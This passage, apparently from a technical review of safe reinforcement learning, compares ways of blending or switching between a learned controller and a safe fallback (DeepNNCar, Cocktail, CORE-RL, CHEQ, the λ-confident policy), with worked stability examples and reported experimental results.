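Blending also slowed the control loop. Each single controller took about 80 milliseconds per cycle, while the hand-tuned blend took 120 milliseconds and the learned blend 130. At 0.65 m/s, the car moves 5.2 cm in 80 milliseconds and 8.5 cm in 130, which is almost all of the 9 cm it needs for a turn.

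Running both controllers also overheated the car's computer, a Raspberry Pi, which slows down above 70 °C. When the team's software predicts overheating, it moves the table lookup to a nearby computer over Wi-Fi. This lengthens the cycle to about 140 milliseconds and lowers the car's average speed from 0.42 to 0.34 m/s. The car also then depends on the network connection, which Ramakrishna and colleagues call a significant problem.

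### No guarantee to inherit

The safety proof for Simplex relies on a region that the system never leaves under the fallback. DeepNNCar has no such region because the car leaves the track when the fallback drives alone, so even a gate that always set w = 1 would guarantee nothing. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore limit their method to soft constraints and leave hard ones to future work.

The lane detector is another weakness because it supplies the fallback's steering, the safety term of the reward and the signal that stops the car. Bright light reflecting off the tarps makes the detector fail, so the team controlled the lighting. If the detector mistook a reflection for a lane marking during training, the program could receive a positive reward while the car was off the track. The fallback would also steer wrongly, and the car would not receive the stop signal.

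The detector also cannot distinguish a curve from a drift toward the edge, since it detects one marking in both cases. In a curve, d is therefore 1/2 even if the car is centered, and the reward depends only on speed until both markings disappear. A separate position sensor would help with both problems. Burruss and colleagues tracked the car with radio sensors in their demonstration, but used the position for a display and not for the reward.

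The table had gaps. Ramakrishna and colleagues list 33 combinations of steering angles but give learned weights for only 12, because the tracks were small and had no sharp left turns. If the table groups steering angles into these 33 combinations, it has about 28,000 states and 256,000 state-action pairs. In a state it had never explored, the car could choose a wrong action, which caused occasional departures. Five exploration runs were enough to solve the problem on these tracks, although 5,000 steps can cover at most 2% of the pairs. A larger track would need more exploration.

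### A return to the hard switch

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, replaces the blend with a hard switch in a simulated full-size car. A neural network trained on past drives predicts each controller's speed and risk of collision, and the gate switches to the fallback when the fallback has the better combined score. To decide when to switch back, a planner simulates 500 possible futures and penalizes frequent switching. This takes 0.94 seconds on average, which is acceptable because the fallback is driving in the meantime.

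The handover is abrupt and the fallback cannot handle the learned controller's top speed, so the design slows the car first. To save computation, it runs only one controller at a time and lets the other warm up before switching to it.

The learned controller alone failed to complete the downtown track in all 30 runs, and the fallback alone failed several times on another track. The combined system had a median safety score of 1, the best possible, on all four tracks, but the median could be 1 even if almost half of the runs failed. Luo and colleagues state that their data-driven approach is not verifiable, and they assume that a real application would add a verified rule for switching to the fallback.

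### Cocktail: from a mixture to one network

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also learns the weights of a mixture. It starts with several existing controllers, which it calls experts, and uses a neural network to assign each one a weight based on the current state. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for leaving the safe region and a reward for saving energy. *Cocktail* then replaces the mixture with a single network that verification software can analyze more easily.

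The weights vary continuously, can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they do not correspond to a single w. The mixture can act more strongly than any of its experts, up to the limits of the motor. For example, two experts that both propose −0.5 would produce −1 with weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

In the second stage, called distillation, a new network learns to imitate the mixture. The training program disturbs the states it sees and penalizes large parameters, which keeps the network's output from changing sharply when the state changes slightly. Wang and colleagues tested the results on three simulated systems from 500 random starting states each. The share of starts from which the system stayed safe was:

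| System | Better single expert | Switching between experts | Learned mixture | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 85% | 88.4% | 98% | 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | 91% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 99% |
| Cart-pole | 84% | 90.4% | 99% | 98.6% |

On all three systems, the mixture was safer than switching, and distillation kept nearly all of the gain or added to it. The final system also runs only one network instead of two controllers and a gate.

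The Cocktail paper proves that the best possible weighting earns at least as much reward as any single expert or any rule for switching between them. This holds because a weight of 1 for one expert and 0 for the others reproduces that expert. The proof relies on an earlier theorem to show that training finds the best weighting. The proof covers only reward and does not show that the system stays safe.

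Evidence of safety comes from a separate analysis of the distilled network. For the oscillator, the software took about 32 minutes to compute a set of states that the system never leaves under this network. The same analysis took around 11 hours for a network distilled without the extra measures, and existing tools could not verify the mixture. For the three-variable system, the analysis covered only the first 15 control steps from one small set of starting states. DeepNNCar had no comparable proof for any of its controllers, but Cocktail obtains one by running the distilled network in place of the blend.

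## Weights set from the learner's own uncertainty: CORE-RL and CHEQ

DeepNNCar and Cocktail choose their weights to increase reward, whereas CORE-RL (2019) and CHEQ (2024) set theirs from an estimate of how well the learner can predict what its actions will lead to. When the learner's predictions look unreliable, the fallback gets more weight, so it has the most influence early in training and in unfamiliar states.

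### Penalizing distance from the baseline

Cheng and colleagues developed CORE-RL, short for control regularized reinforcement learning, mainly to make training more reliable. They cite 100 training runs of a simulated walking humanoid. Many reached high rewards, but the results varied enormously.

Regularization adds a penalty to an optimization problem to keep the solution close to something simpler, in this case the baseline. Let a_L be the learned action and a_F the baseline's. The regularized action u minimizes

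(u − a_L)² + λ(u − a_F)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative with respect to u is 2(u − a_L) + 2λ(u − a_F), which is zero at

u = (a_L + λa_F)/(1 + λ).

This is a blend with fallback weight w = λ/(1 + λ), so w is 0.5 when λ = 1, 0.8 when λ = 4 and 0.9 when λ = 9. In the temperature example at x = 4, the smallest safe weight of 0.4 corresponds to λ = 2/3. The blended action is also the closest action to a_L within a certain distance of a_F, and that distance shrinks as λ grows.

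The equivalence holds for one state and a given learned action, so training a network with the penalty in its objective may produce a different controller. When Cheng and colleagues tried this on cart-pole, they got lower rewards than with blending, and results still varied widely between runs. Pre-training the network on the baseline did not solve the problem.

### Less variance, more bias

The baseline is the same in every training run, so only the term (1 − w)a_L differs between runs. The variance of the executed action is therefore (1 − w)² times that of the learned action, or 4% at λ = 4. This calculation assumes that training with and without the baseline uses the same learning rate and gradient estimates. It does not directly predict how much the reward will vary.

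Blending biases the executed action toward the baseline's, even when the learned controller is right. Suppose the best action is +1, the learned controller proposes it, and the baseline proposes −1. With a baseline weight of w = 0.4, the system executes +0.2. This misses the best action by 0.8, which is w times the distance between the baseline's action and the best one. The learner could compensate by proposing more than +1, but only if the actuator's range extends that far.

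Cheng and colleagues state a similar bound in total variation distance, which measures how differently two controllers spread their probability over the possible actions. In their proof, the blend picks the learned action with probability 1 − w and the baseline's with probability w, whereas the actual blend averages the two actions. In the example, a controller that always outputs +0.2 and one that always outputs +1 never choose the same action, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, which exceeds the bound of 0.4. The claim does hold if bias means the distance between the actions themselves.

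### Setting λ from the critic's prediction error

A fixed λ ignores what the learner has learned so far. CORE-RL can instead compute λ at every step from the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the critic's old and new estimates that also drives its training. The rule is

λ = λ_max × (1 − e^(−C|δ|)),

where the designer chooses λ_max and C. The idea comes from a branch of adaptive control that weights several controllers by how well each one's model fits the plant. The learned controller has no model of the plant, so Cheng and colleagues judge it by its critic.

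In the first section's example, the critic's old estimate was 30 and the new one 22, an error of 8. Cramer and colleagues later tested CORE-RL on a racing task with λ_max = 7 and C = 0.02. With these values, an error of 8 gives λ = 1.03 and w = 0.51, an error of 1 gives w = 0.12, and an error of zero gives w = 0. The weight w stays below 0.875 however large the error is.

The weight also lags by one step. Computing δ requires the next state, which is not yet known when the weight must be set, so CORE-RL uses the error from the previous step and assumes that neighboring states have similar errors.

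### A stability region for an H-infinity baseline

CORE-RL's stability theorem requires the baseline to be an H-infinity controller, which is designed to limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. The number ζ measures the share of the disturbance that reaches the output, so a smaller ζ means a more robust controller. Cheng and colleagues treat the learned controller as one more disturbance that the baseline must withstand. They conclude that the state moves toward the equilibrium until it enters a region around it, and then stays in that region. The region is smaller with a larger λ, a more robust baseline or a more accurate model.

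A system with one state variable shows why. Let

ds/dt = s + u + d,

where d is a model error of at most 0.2 in either direction. The baseline is u = −3s, and the learned action differs from it by some amount e of at most 2. Under the blend,

ds/dt = −2s + d + (1 − w)e.

The state must move toward zero whenever 2|s| exceeds 0.2 + 2(1 − w), so it settles within 0.1 + (1 − w) of zero. This bound is 1.1 at w = 0, 0.3 at w = 0.8 and 0.2 at w = 0.9. It can't fall below 0.1, because the fallback weight doesn't reduce the model error. A stronger baseline, u = −5s, would halve these bounds if e still stayed within 2.

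In the general case, s is a vector and ds/dt = As + Bu + d. The size of d is at most C_D, and the two controllers' actions differ by at most C_π. As in the Simplex pendulum, the Lyapunov function is sᵀPs, with P now taken from the H-infinity design. It decreases whenever s lies outside the region

|s| ≤ (2/σ) × (‖P‖C_D + (1 − w)‖PB‖C_π).

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. The number σ measures the baseline's robustness and is the smallest singular value of C₁ᵀC₁ + PB₁B₁ᵀP/ζ², where B₁ describes how disturbances enter the system and C₁ describes which outputs the design protects. Since 1 − w = 1/(1 + λ), a larger λ shrinks only the second term.

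Cheng and colleagues conclude that the state stays in this ball. Strictly, the argument confines it to the smallest ellipsoid sᵀPs ≤ c that contains the ball, because the state can leave the ball while sᵀPs is falling. If w varies, the guarantee also has to use the smallest value the gate can choose. The prediction-error rule for λ allows w = 0, so the guaranteed region is no smaller than with the learned controller alone.

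### The assumption that the controllers stay close

The theorem relies mainly on C_π, the bound on the difference between the two controllers' actions. Li and colleagues object that the controllers may behave entirely differently when the state is far from equilibrium, and that the bound often fails to hold or is hard to verify. They also ask what there is to gain from combining two controllers that are already known to be similar.

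The one-variable system shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the learned controller can output only values between −1 and +1. It then differs from the baseline u = −3s by up to 3|s| + 1, which is 4 at s = 1 and 10 at s = 3. At w = 0.2, the blend gives

ds/dt = 0.4s + 0.8a_L + d.

From s = 3, the state moves further away even if the learned controller pushes back as hard as it can and the model error helps (1.2 − 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.2). This is consistent with the theorem. With C_π = 10, the state is certain to move inward only beyond 4.1, but the bound of 10 is valid only up to 3, so there is no guarantee. A limit on the learned controller's output is enough to cause this, even if the controller is well trained. Li and colleagues' result that a blend of two stable controllers can be unstable is a further reason for caution.

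### What the CORE-RL experiments measured

Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL in simulation on three tasks, mainly with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method. They compared several fixed values of λ with the adaptive rule:

| Task | Baseline | Runs per setting | Best fixed λ | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | H-infinity controller | 6 | about 4 | 0.80 |
| Car-following | Accelerates or brakes at fixed rates | 6 | about 5 | 0.83 |
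| Racing simulator | Simple linear controllers | 5 | intermediate values | – |

The cart-pole baseline came from a linear model with errors of about 60% in the masses and lengths. The car-following task used recordings of a line of cars on an 8-mile stretch of public road. The learner controlled the fourth car in a chain of five, in 10-second episodes, and earned reward for saving fuel and keeping its distance from the cars in front and behind.

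On all three tasks, the blended controllers did better on average than DDPG alone, and with suitable values of λ they also beat the baseline. A small λ gave poor results that varied a lot between runs, while a large λ gave consistent results but left the learner little room to improve on the baseline. The adaptive rule performed well on all three tasks and gave the best controller on the racing task. The best fixed weights were surprisingly high, with the baseline supplying about 80% of the action. This may partly reflect how little data the learner had, which is how Cheng and colleagues explain the poor results at low λ on the car-following task.

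There is less evidence on safety. On cart-pole, the largest deviation from equilibrium across all training episodes stayed within the predicted region and shrank as λ grew. The other two baselines are not H-infinity controllers, so the theorem does not cover them. In the car-following task, collisions appear only as penalties in the reward, and the paper does not report how many occurred. It also does not establish how bad a baseline can be before it stops helping.

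### CHEQ: disagreement among critics

CHEQ (contextualized hybrid ensemble Q-learning) trains five critics and uses their disagreement to set the weight w. The critics should agree in situations where they have plenty of training data, and their random differences should show in unfamiliar ones. Cramer and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the five estimates. In their racing experiments, w is 0 when the standard deviation is below 0.03, rises linearly between 0.03 and 0.15, and is 0.8 above that.

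For example, if the critics estimate the return at 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the standard deviation is 0.14 and w is 0.74 at the next step. The learned controller always contributes at least a fifth of the action, however much the critics disagree. The two thresholds depend on the size of the rewards, so Cramer and colleagues set them from the range of disagreement in one training run. Lowering the upper threshold slightly reduced both failures and returns.

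If all five critics trained on identical data, they might become too similar. Each new piece of experience therefore goes to each critic with a probability of 80%. The ensemble also allows 20 network updates per step without destabilizing training, so the learner needs less driving experience.

### Why the learner must see the weight

The rule that sets the weight w changes as the critics improve, so the same proposed action in the same state can have different effects at different points in training. CHEQ therefore gives the actor and the critics the current weight as an extra input. It also trains them on the action the learner proposed rather than the blended action the system executed.

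Cramer and colleagues use cart-pole to show that the learner needs both to train on its own proposed actions and to see the weight. Their deliberately bad baseline always pushes the cart left with the same force F. In the first test, the weight w is fixed at 0.5. When the pole is upright and still, the best executed force is zero. A learner trained on executed actions therefore learns to output zero, but the system then executes half of the baseline's push and the pole falls. The learner cannot find the correction because its training data contain only the blended force. A learner trained on its own proposals learns to push right with force F, which cancels the baseline's push, and it balances the pole even without seeing the weight.

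In the second test, w falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. To hold the pole still, the learner must now output wF/(1 − w), which is 4F at w = 0.8, F at w = 0.5 and F/4 at w = 0.2. Only the learner that is given w succeeds. The learner that isn't given w has only one output for all of these cases. The one trained on executed actions diverges early in training, when those actions have little to do with its proposals, and it does not recover as its share grows.

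A learner that sees the weight can also learn to cancel a good fallback. These tests do not examine this drawback, because their baseline is one that should be cancelled. In the temperature example at x = 0.5, the fallback proposes −0.6. If w is 0.4, the learner can execute +0.3 by proposing +0.9, since the blend is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.3. At x = 4 the limit on the heater prevents this, because the blend is only +0.2 even when the learner proposes full heating. The fallback's authority at a given w therefore depends on how far the learner can push in the opposite direction.

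### Failures during training and on new tracks

The main experiment is a simulated race where the car must drive close to the limit of its tires' grip to score well. The baseline follows the center line at up to 8 m/s. Cramer and colleagues trained each method ten times for 1.5 million steps on one track and counted a failure each time the car left it.

With 20 updates per step, CHEQ averaged fewer than 20 failures over all of training and reached the highest return. The baseline alone never failed but drove slowly. With one update per step, CHEQ still failed much less often than CORE-RL or Bayesian controller fusion, which sets the weight from disagreement among ten actors. A fixed weight of 0.5 led to fewer failures than this version of CHEQ, but much lower returns.

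The weight rule accounts for only part of the improvement. An ensemble learner with 20 updates and no baseline also failed far less often than a standard learner, because it learned faster. When Cramer and colleagues retrained CORE-RL with the weight as an extra input, it earned higher returns, trained more stably and failed less often, although CHEQ still had the fewest failures. These gains suggest that showing the learner its weight helps regardless of which uncertainty measure sets the weight.

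Ten trained controllers then drove on ten new tracks without further training. CHEQ completed 97 of 100 runs with one update per step and 95 with 20 updates, while the baseline completed all 100. In the failed runs, the critics disagreed and the gate shifted control toward the baseline, but the baseline could not prevent the failure.

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, applied CHEQ to a real robot arm that polishes a curved workpiece. In simulation, CHEQ failed 56 times during training, while a standard learner without safety limits failed more than 6,000 times. With safety limits, the standard learner did not learn the task. The real arm trained for eight hours and exceeded its limits on position, orientation, speed or force five times. The final controller still relied mostly on the baseline, with w at about 0.8.

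Early in training, the weight also jumped so much from step to step that the robot's arm chattered, although avoiding chatter is one of the usual arguments for blending. These jumps had done no harm in simulation. The team averaged the disagreement over 10 steps (half a second), which makes the motion smoother but the gate slower to react to a sudden problem. The paper states that CHEQ has no theoretical safety guarantee.

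### When the critic is wrong and confident

Both rules fail if the critic is wrong but its uncertainty measure is low. For CORE-RL, this can happen because the prediction error compares two estimates from the same critic, so errors in the same direction mostly cancel. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the critic overestimates the return by 10 in both the current state and the next. The prediction error is 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, and with the settings above w is about 0.01. A critic that overestimates the return throughout a dangerous region would therefore leave the learned controller in charge there.

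Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this is a general weakness. For γ = 0.99, an average prediction error of 1 can occur with an average error in the estimated return of anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If the data lack a relevant transition, the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong even when the prediction error is zero on all the data. In their experiments, critics trained to minimize the prediction error directly had the smallest prediction errors but estimated the return less accurately than critics trained by the usual iterative method. They did not test CORE-RL, and Cheng and colleagues do not compare their λ with the critic's true error, so it is unknown how often CORE-RL's critic has a small prediction error but a large error in its estimated return.

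An ensemble avoids this particular cancellation, but its critics can agree and still be wrong. If all five critics estimate a return of 5 and the true value is −5, their disagreement is zero and so is w. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even critics trained on separate parts of a dataset tend to be too alike, so their spread understates the uncertainty. CHEQ's critics also share a training target, the lower of two randomly chosen critics' estimates. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that similar shared targets can turn estimates that should be cautious into optimistic ones, which happened in 221 of its 1,000 simulated examples. The paper studies learning from a fixed dataset, so its result is a reason to check CHEQ's uncertainty measure but does not show that the measure fails.

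Disagreement rose in each of CHEQ's failures on new tracks, so those failures were not confident errors. Cramer and colleagues do not report what the critics estimated before the failures during training, so it is unknown how many of those were confident errors. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a more recent switching design for laboratory robots, has the same gap. It uses disagreement among several learned controllers and states the link between disagreement and prediction error as a hypothesis.

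### Uncertainty is not danger

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not measure how close the system is to its limits. In the temperature example, if the reward includes no penalty for overheating, a well-trained critic correctly predicts that heating at x = 4 earns a high return. Its prediction error is close to zero, the members of an ensemble would agree, and both rules would set w near 0, although safety requires at least 0.4. Conversely, if the process were at its set point but in an unfamiliar operating mode, both rules would bring in the fallback even though the process was in no danger of exceeding its limits. This would lower the reward but do no harm.

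CHEQ's failures on new tracks show a third possibility, in which uncertainty and danger coincide but the gate reacts too late. The learned controller drives faster than the baseline would, so it can reach a curve at a speed from which the baseline cannot recover. Simplex would have checked for this before each action. CORE-RL and CHEQ don't define a recoverable region, so they can't make this check, and raising w helps little once the baseline can no longer recover.

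A gate can also use uncertainty to make an estimate of danger more cautious. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hard switch. The method uses a learned model of the system to predict the safety cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback, and it adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If this penalised prediction plus the cost so far reaches a fixed budget, the fallback takes over. For example, with a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and a predicted cost of 3, the learned action goes ahead if there is no penalty (ignoring discounting). A penalty of 4 would raise the total to 11, and the fallback would take over.

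Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof requires a safe fallback and a model whose error bars contain the true system everywhere. A confidently wrong model would violate the second condition, so the guarantee does not cover the errors that CORE-RL and CHEQ leave untested.

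## Two stable controllers whose blend is unstable, and a weight that only falls

Some systems are stable under either controller alone but unstable under a mixture of the two, so a better estimate of uncertainty would not determine which values of w are safe. The temperature example is simpler because giving the fallback more weight is always safer.

### Two controllers that form a loop

Take a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and an actuator for each. A linear controller u = −Kx turns the dynamics x(next) = Ax + Bu into x(next) = Fx, where F = A − BK is called the closed-loop matrix. The system is stable if every eigenvalue of F is smaller than 1 in size. Suppose the two controllers give these matrices, written row by row:

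learned: [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

fallback: [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Under the learned controller, x₂ halves at every step, while x₁ becomes half its old value plus twice the old value of x₂. So x₁ may grow for a step or two, but it decays to zero as x₂ shrinks. The fallback does the same with the two variables exchanged.

The blend has the closed-loop matrix [[0.5, 2(1 − w)], [2w, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are

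0.5 ± 2√(w(1 − w)).

The larger one exceeds 1 when w(1 − w) is above 1/16, which is true for every w from about 0.067 to 0.933. At w = 0.5 it is 1.5. Each controller lets one variable feed the other in one direction only, but the blend contains both connections, and a disturbance can go round the loop and grow. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1, the state develops as follows:

| Steps | Learned controller alone | Blend with w = 0.5 | Switching at every step |
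|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.25) | (2.25, 2.25) | (1.25, 5.25) |
| 4 | (1.06, 0.06) | (5.06, 5.06) | (5.56, 23.6) |
| 6 | (0.39, 0.02) | (11.4, 11.4) | (25.0, 105.7) |

The last column shows that a hard switch does not avoid the problem and that rapid switching is worse here than blending. A minimum dwell time of five steps fixes the switch, because each controller then shrinks any state it receives before handing over. A blend with a fixed weight in the unstable range has no comparable remedy, and a blend whose weight passes through that range has to do so quickly.

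### What the theorem covers

Suppose the system has more than one state variable and B is a square matrix of full rank, so that there are as many independent actuators as state variables. Li and colleagues prove that, for any weight strictly between 0 and 1 and any linear controller K₁ for which A − BK₁ is not zero, there is a second linear controller K₂ that stabilizes the system by itself but whose blend with K₁ at that weight is unstable.

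The proof builds K₂ much like the example. When B is square and invertible, a suitable choice of K can produce any closed-loop matrix. If the closed-loop matrix under K₁ has a nonzero off-diagonal entry, the proof chooses K₂ so that its closed-loop matrix is triangular. Small diagonal entries make this matrix stable, and a large entry sits opposite the nonzero entry in K₁'s matrix. In the blend, the two states linked by these entries affect each other, and a large enough entry makes the blend as unstable as desired.

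The theorem's statement should exclude one case, as a lemma in the proof does. If the matrix of K₁ is a multiple of the identity, such as 0.5 times the identity, K₁ scales every state by the same factor. The blend's eigenvalues are then weighted averages of that factor and the eigenvalues of K₂. When both controllers are stable, these averages are all below 1 in magnitude, so the blend is stable too.

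Blending two stable controllers cannot destabilize a one-dimensional linear system, for the same reason. With one state variable, F is a single number, and it lies between −1 and 1 for a stable controller. Any weighted average of two such numbers also lies between −1 and 1, even if w changes at every step. Tests on such a system therefore cannot reveal the instability that blending can cause in larger ones.

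The theorem describes a worst case, in which K₂ is chosen after the weight. It does not show that blending a typical trained network with a typical fallback will cause instability, and it does not cover cart-pole, which has four state variables and one motor. However, Li and colleagues note that the set of stabilizing linear controllers is not convex in general, so the average of two stabilizing controllers can fail to stabilize the system. CORE-RL's stability result avoids this problem by assuming that the two controllers stay close to each other.

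### Two ways around an obstacle

Blending can also fail without any feedback loop. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. The learned controller would pass with the car's center 1 m to the left of the obstacle's center, and the fallback would pass 1 m to the right. If the car's path shifts in proportion to the steering and w stays fixed, the car arrives 2w − 1 meters to the right of the obstacle's center, so an even blend drives straight at it. If the centers must be at least 0.6 m apart to avoid a collision, either controller alone is safe, but the car hits the obstacle for every w between 0.2 and 0.8.

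This example comes from shared control, where a machine's commands are combined with a human operator's. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that a weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe, and describes the designer's dilemma in choosing the weights. With nearly equal weights, the robot may collide. If the machine has most of the weight, it overrides an operator who had made a safe choice, and if the operator has most of the weight, the machine is not helping. The problem is still relevant because blending has become the dominant approach in shared control, according to *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025).

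A collision guard that ignores unsafe commands from the operator is an obvious patch, but it can do harm. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A crowd blocks a robot's way to a service elevator. The operator hears a signal, knows that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard rejects the command because the way is still blocked, and the robot gets caught at the edge of the moving crowd.

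Trautman's alternative is to consider several safe routes and choose the one that best fits both parties. In the car example, the machine would give up its preferred route on the right for its second-best route on the left, close to the operator's. The 2015 paper proves that averaging is in general not optimal when either party has more than one plausible route, but it reports no experiments. Similarly, a fallback that can pass an obstacle on either side could choose the same side as the learned controller, and the average of the two would then miss the obstacle.

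If the fallback must take over and a gradual gate raises w slowly from 0 to 1, the car spends part of the maneuver steering toward the obstacle. A hard switch avoids this by skipping the middle values, provided it happens early enough and does not flip back and forth.

### A condition that makes a blend safe

Two assumptions are enough to rule out both failures. The first is that the next state is affine in the action, meaning that it equals a term that does not depend on the action plus a matrix times the action. Both parts may depend on the current state in any way. The next state under the blend is then the same weighted average of the next states under the two controllers:

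x(blend) = (1 − w) × x(learned) + w × x(fallback).

The other assumption is that a convex function V marks out the recoverable region as the set of states with V ≤ 1. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never more than the weighted average of its values there. The pendulum's sᵀPs is an example. Write V_learned and V_fallback for the values of V at the two possible next states. Convexity gives

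V(blend) ≤ (1 − w) × V_learned + w × V_fallback.

If V_learned is at most 1, the gate can set w = 0. Otherwise, the right-hand side is at most 1 when

w ≥ (V_learned − 1)/(V_learned − V_fallback).

Once V is at or below 1, the fallback keeps it there, so a suitable w always exists. If the gate recomputes this weight at every step, the induction behind Simplex also applies to the blend, and the state never leaves the region.

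In the temperature example, the recoverable region is |x| ≤ 5, so we can use V = |x|/5. At x = 4, the learned action leads to 5.8 and the fallback's to 3.8, so V_learned = 1.16 and V_fallback = 0.76. The formula then gives w ≥ 0.16/0.40 = 0.4, which matches the earlier direct calculation. With V = (x/5)², which describes the same region, it gives w ≥ 0.45. The bound is exact only if V is linear between the two next states, so a more strongly curved V gives the fallback somewhat more weight.

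Keeping the state in the region is a weaker requirement than moving it towards the target. To find the weight needed to move it towards the target, we replace the 1 in the numerator with the current value of V. At x = 4, V is 0.8, and the required weight rises to 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. At that weight the next state is exactly 4, so the temperature falls only if the weight is above 0.9.

The same calculation would have prevented the instability in the matrix example. The function V = 8x₁² + x₂² falls at every step under the fallback. At the state (1, 1), V is 9, and its next value would be 50.25 under the learned controller and 8.25 under the fallback. The formula gives w ≥ 41.25/42, or about 0.98, which is above the unstable range. If both controllers had reduced the same convex V at every state, the blend would have been stable at any weight. Because the blend is unstable at some weights, no such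 V exists for these two controllers.

The obstacle example violates the second assumption because the safe positions lie on both sides of a gap, and no convex V can have such a set as its region. A designer could use a separate convex region for each side, but both controllers would have to steer toward the same one.

The formula treats the learned controller as a black box, using only the action it proposes. It still needs everything a Simplex monitor needs, including an accurate model, which here must predict the next state under both actions. If the true growth factor of the temperature process were 1.25, a weight of 0.4 at x = 4 would lead to 5.2 instead of 5, and the process would be lost. Many machines are also only approximately affine over a full control period, and that error needs a margin too.

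### The λ-confident policy

Li and colleagues ask what is possible when the model is too crude for such a check. Their system follows

x(next) = Ax + Bu + f(x, u).

The engineer knows A and B but not the residual f, which contains everything the linear model leaves out and may change from one step to the next. The fallback is a linear-quadratic regulator computed from A and B. The learned controller is already trained, and the gate can only query it for an action. The engineer has a single run and cannot reset the system or retrain the network.

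The adaptive λ-confident policy uses λ, which is 1 − w, as its trust in the learned controller. It starts with λ = 1, so the learned controller has full control. At each later step it does the following:

1. If the state is exactly zero, it leaves λ unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it computes an estimate λ′ of how far the learned controller has deserved trust so far.
3. If λ′ is positive and the previous λ was above a fixed step size α, the new λ is the smaller of λ′ and the previous λ minus α. If either condition fails, λ becomes 0.
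4. It executes the blend with w = 1 − λ.

Trust therefore falls by at least α per step until it reaches zero. With α = 0.01, the fallback gains full control after at most about 100 steps and keeps it permanently, even if the learned controller has been perfect throughout. On a cart-pole system that updates every 0.02 seconds, 100 steps take two seconds.

The learned controller keeps some authority only if the state reaches exactly zero, which a real system with noise will practically never do. Under the paper's assumptions, a system that reaches zero stays there because the residual is zero at that point, so nothing is left to control. In all other cases, the policy gradually shifts control to the fallback and never shifts it back.

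### Estimating trust from past errors

If the linear model were exact, the regulator would be optimal, so a good learned controller should depart from the regulator only to correct for the residual. After each step, the program computes the residual by subtracting the state the linear model predicted from the state that followed. To get the estimate λ′, it works out from the residuals which corrections would have been best and compares them with the corrections the learned controller proposed.

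With one action and equal weighting of all steps, the estimate amounts to

λ′ = (sum of ideal × proposed corrections)/(sum of squared proposed corrections).

This is the slope of a least-squares line. If the learned controller proposed corrections of 2 and 4 where 1 and 2 would have been ideal, λ′ is (2 + 8)/(4 + 16) = 0.5, and halving its corrections would have given the ideal values. If its corrections were in the wrong direction, λ′ is negative and the fallback takes over at once.

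This rule compares the learned controller with what the plant did, whereas CORE-RL and CHEQ rely on a critic's assessment of itself. The derivation assumes linear dynamics and a particular form of learned controller, and Li and colleagues use approximations for a real network. The rule also uses only past behavior, so a controller that has been right so far keeps its weight, apart from the compulsory reduction, even as it enters a region where it is about to fail.

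### Stable in the end

The stability theorem holds for any way of computing λ′ and does not require a good learned controller. Its main assumption is that the residual is zero at the origin and changes slowly. When the state and action change by some amount, f may change by at most C times that amount, where

C < (1 − ρ)/(C_F(1 + ‖K‖)).

Under the fallback, the state of the linear model after t steps is at most C_F × ρᵗ times its starting size. With C_F = 2, ρ = 0.9 and ‖K‖ = 4, the limit on C is 0.01, so the linear model must be very accurate. If C is below its limit, the fallback also stabilizes the true system, and its decay rate worsens from ρ to γ = ρ + C_F × C × (1 + ‖K‖), which is still below 1.

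The rest of the argument is short. The fallback has full control from some step t₀ onward, and it stabilizes the system from any state, so the state shrinks exponentially after t₀. The learned controller can only affect how large the state has become by then. The proof bounds this by

‖x_t‖ ≤ μ^t₀ × (C_F + μ/γ)/(μ/γ − 1) × γ^(t − t₀) × ‖x₀‖,

for t from t₀ onward and μ greater than γ. The number μ grows with ε, which measures how far the learned action can be from the optimal one relative to the size of the state. If the residual is negligible, μ is about C_F × ε × ‖B‖.

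The first factor can be very large. If C_F = 2, ‖B‖ = ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, then μ = 2. With α = 0.1, t₀ can be 10, and the bound allows the state to reach about 3,500 times its starting size. With α = 0.01, t₀ can be 100, and the bound rises to about 4 × 10³⁰ times the starting size.

These are upper bounds, and actual growth may be much smaller, but a simple example shows that it can also be very large. Let x(next) = x + u, with a fallback of u = −0.5x and a faulty learned controller that outputs u = +x. If trust falls by only 0.1 per step, the state peaks at about 19 times its starting size. If it falls by 0.01 per step, the peak is about 200 billion times the starting size. The estimate λ′ would detect this fault at its first update, because the linear model is exact here and there is nothing for the learned controller to correct. But the theorem also allows an estimate that never intervenes,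 and then only α limits the growth.

So the theorem guarantees that the system is stable, but not that it stays within its limits. A larger α shortens the dangerous period, but it also removes the learned controller sooner, even if that controller is good.

### How much performance the theorem protects

Li and colleagues also bound the competitive ratio, which is the policy's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible for a controller that knows all the residuals in advance. Their bound has three parts:

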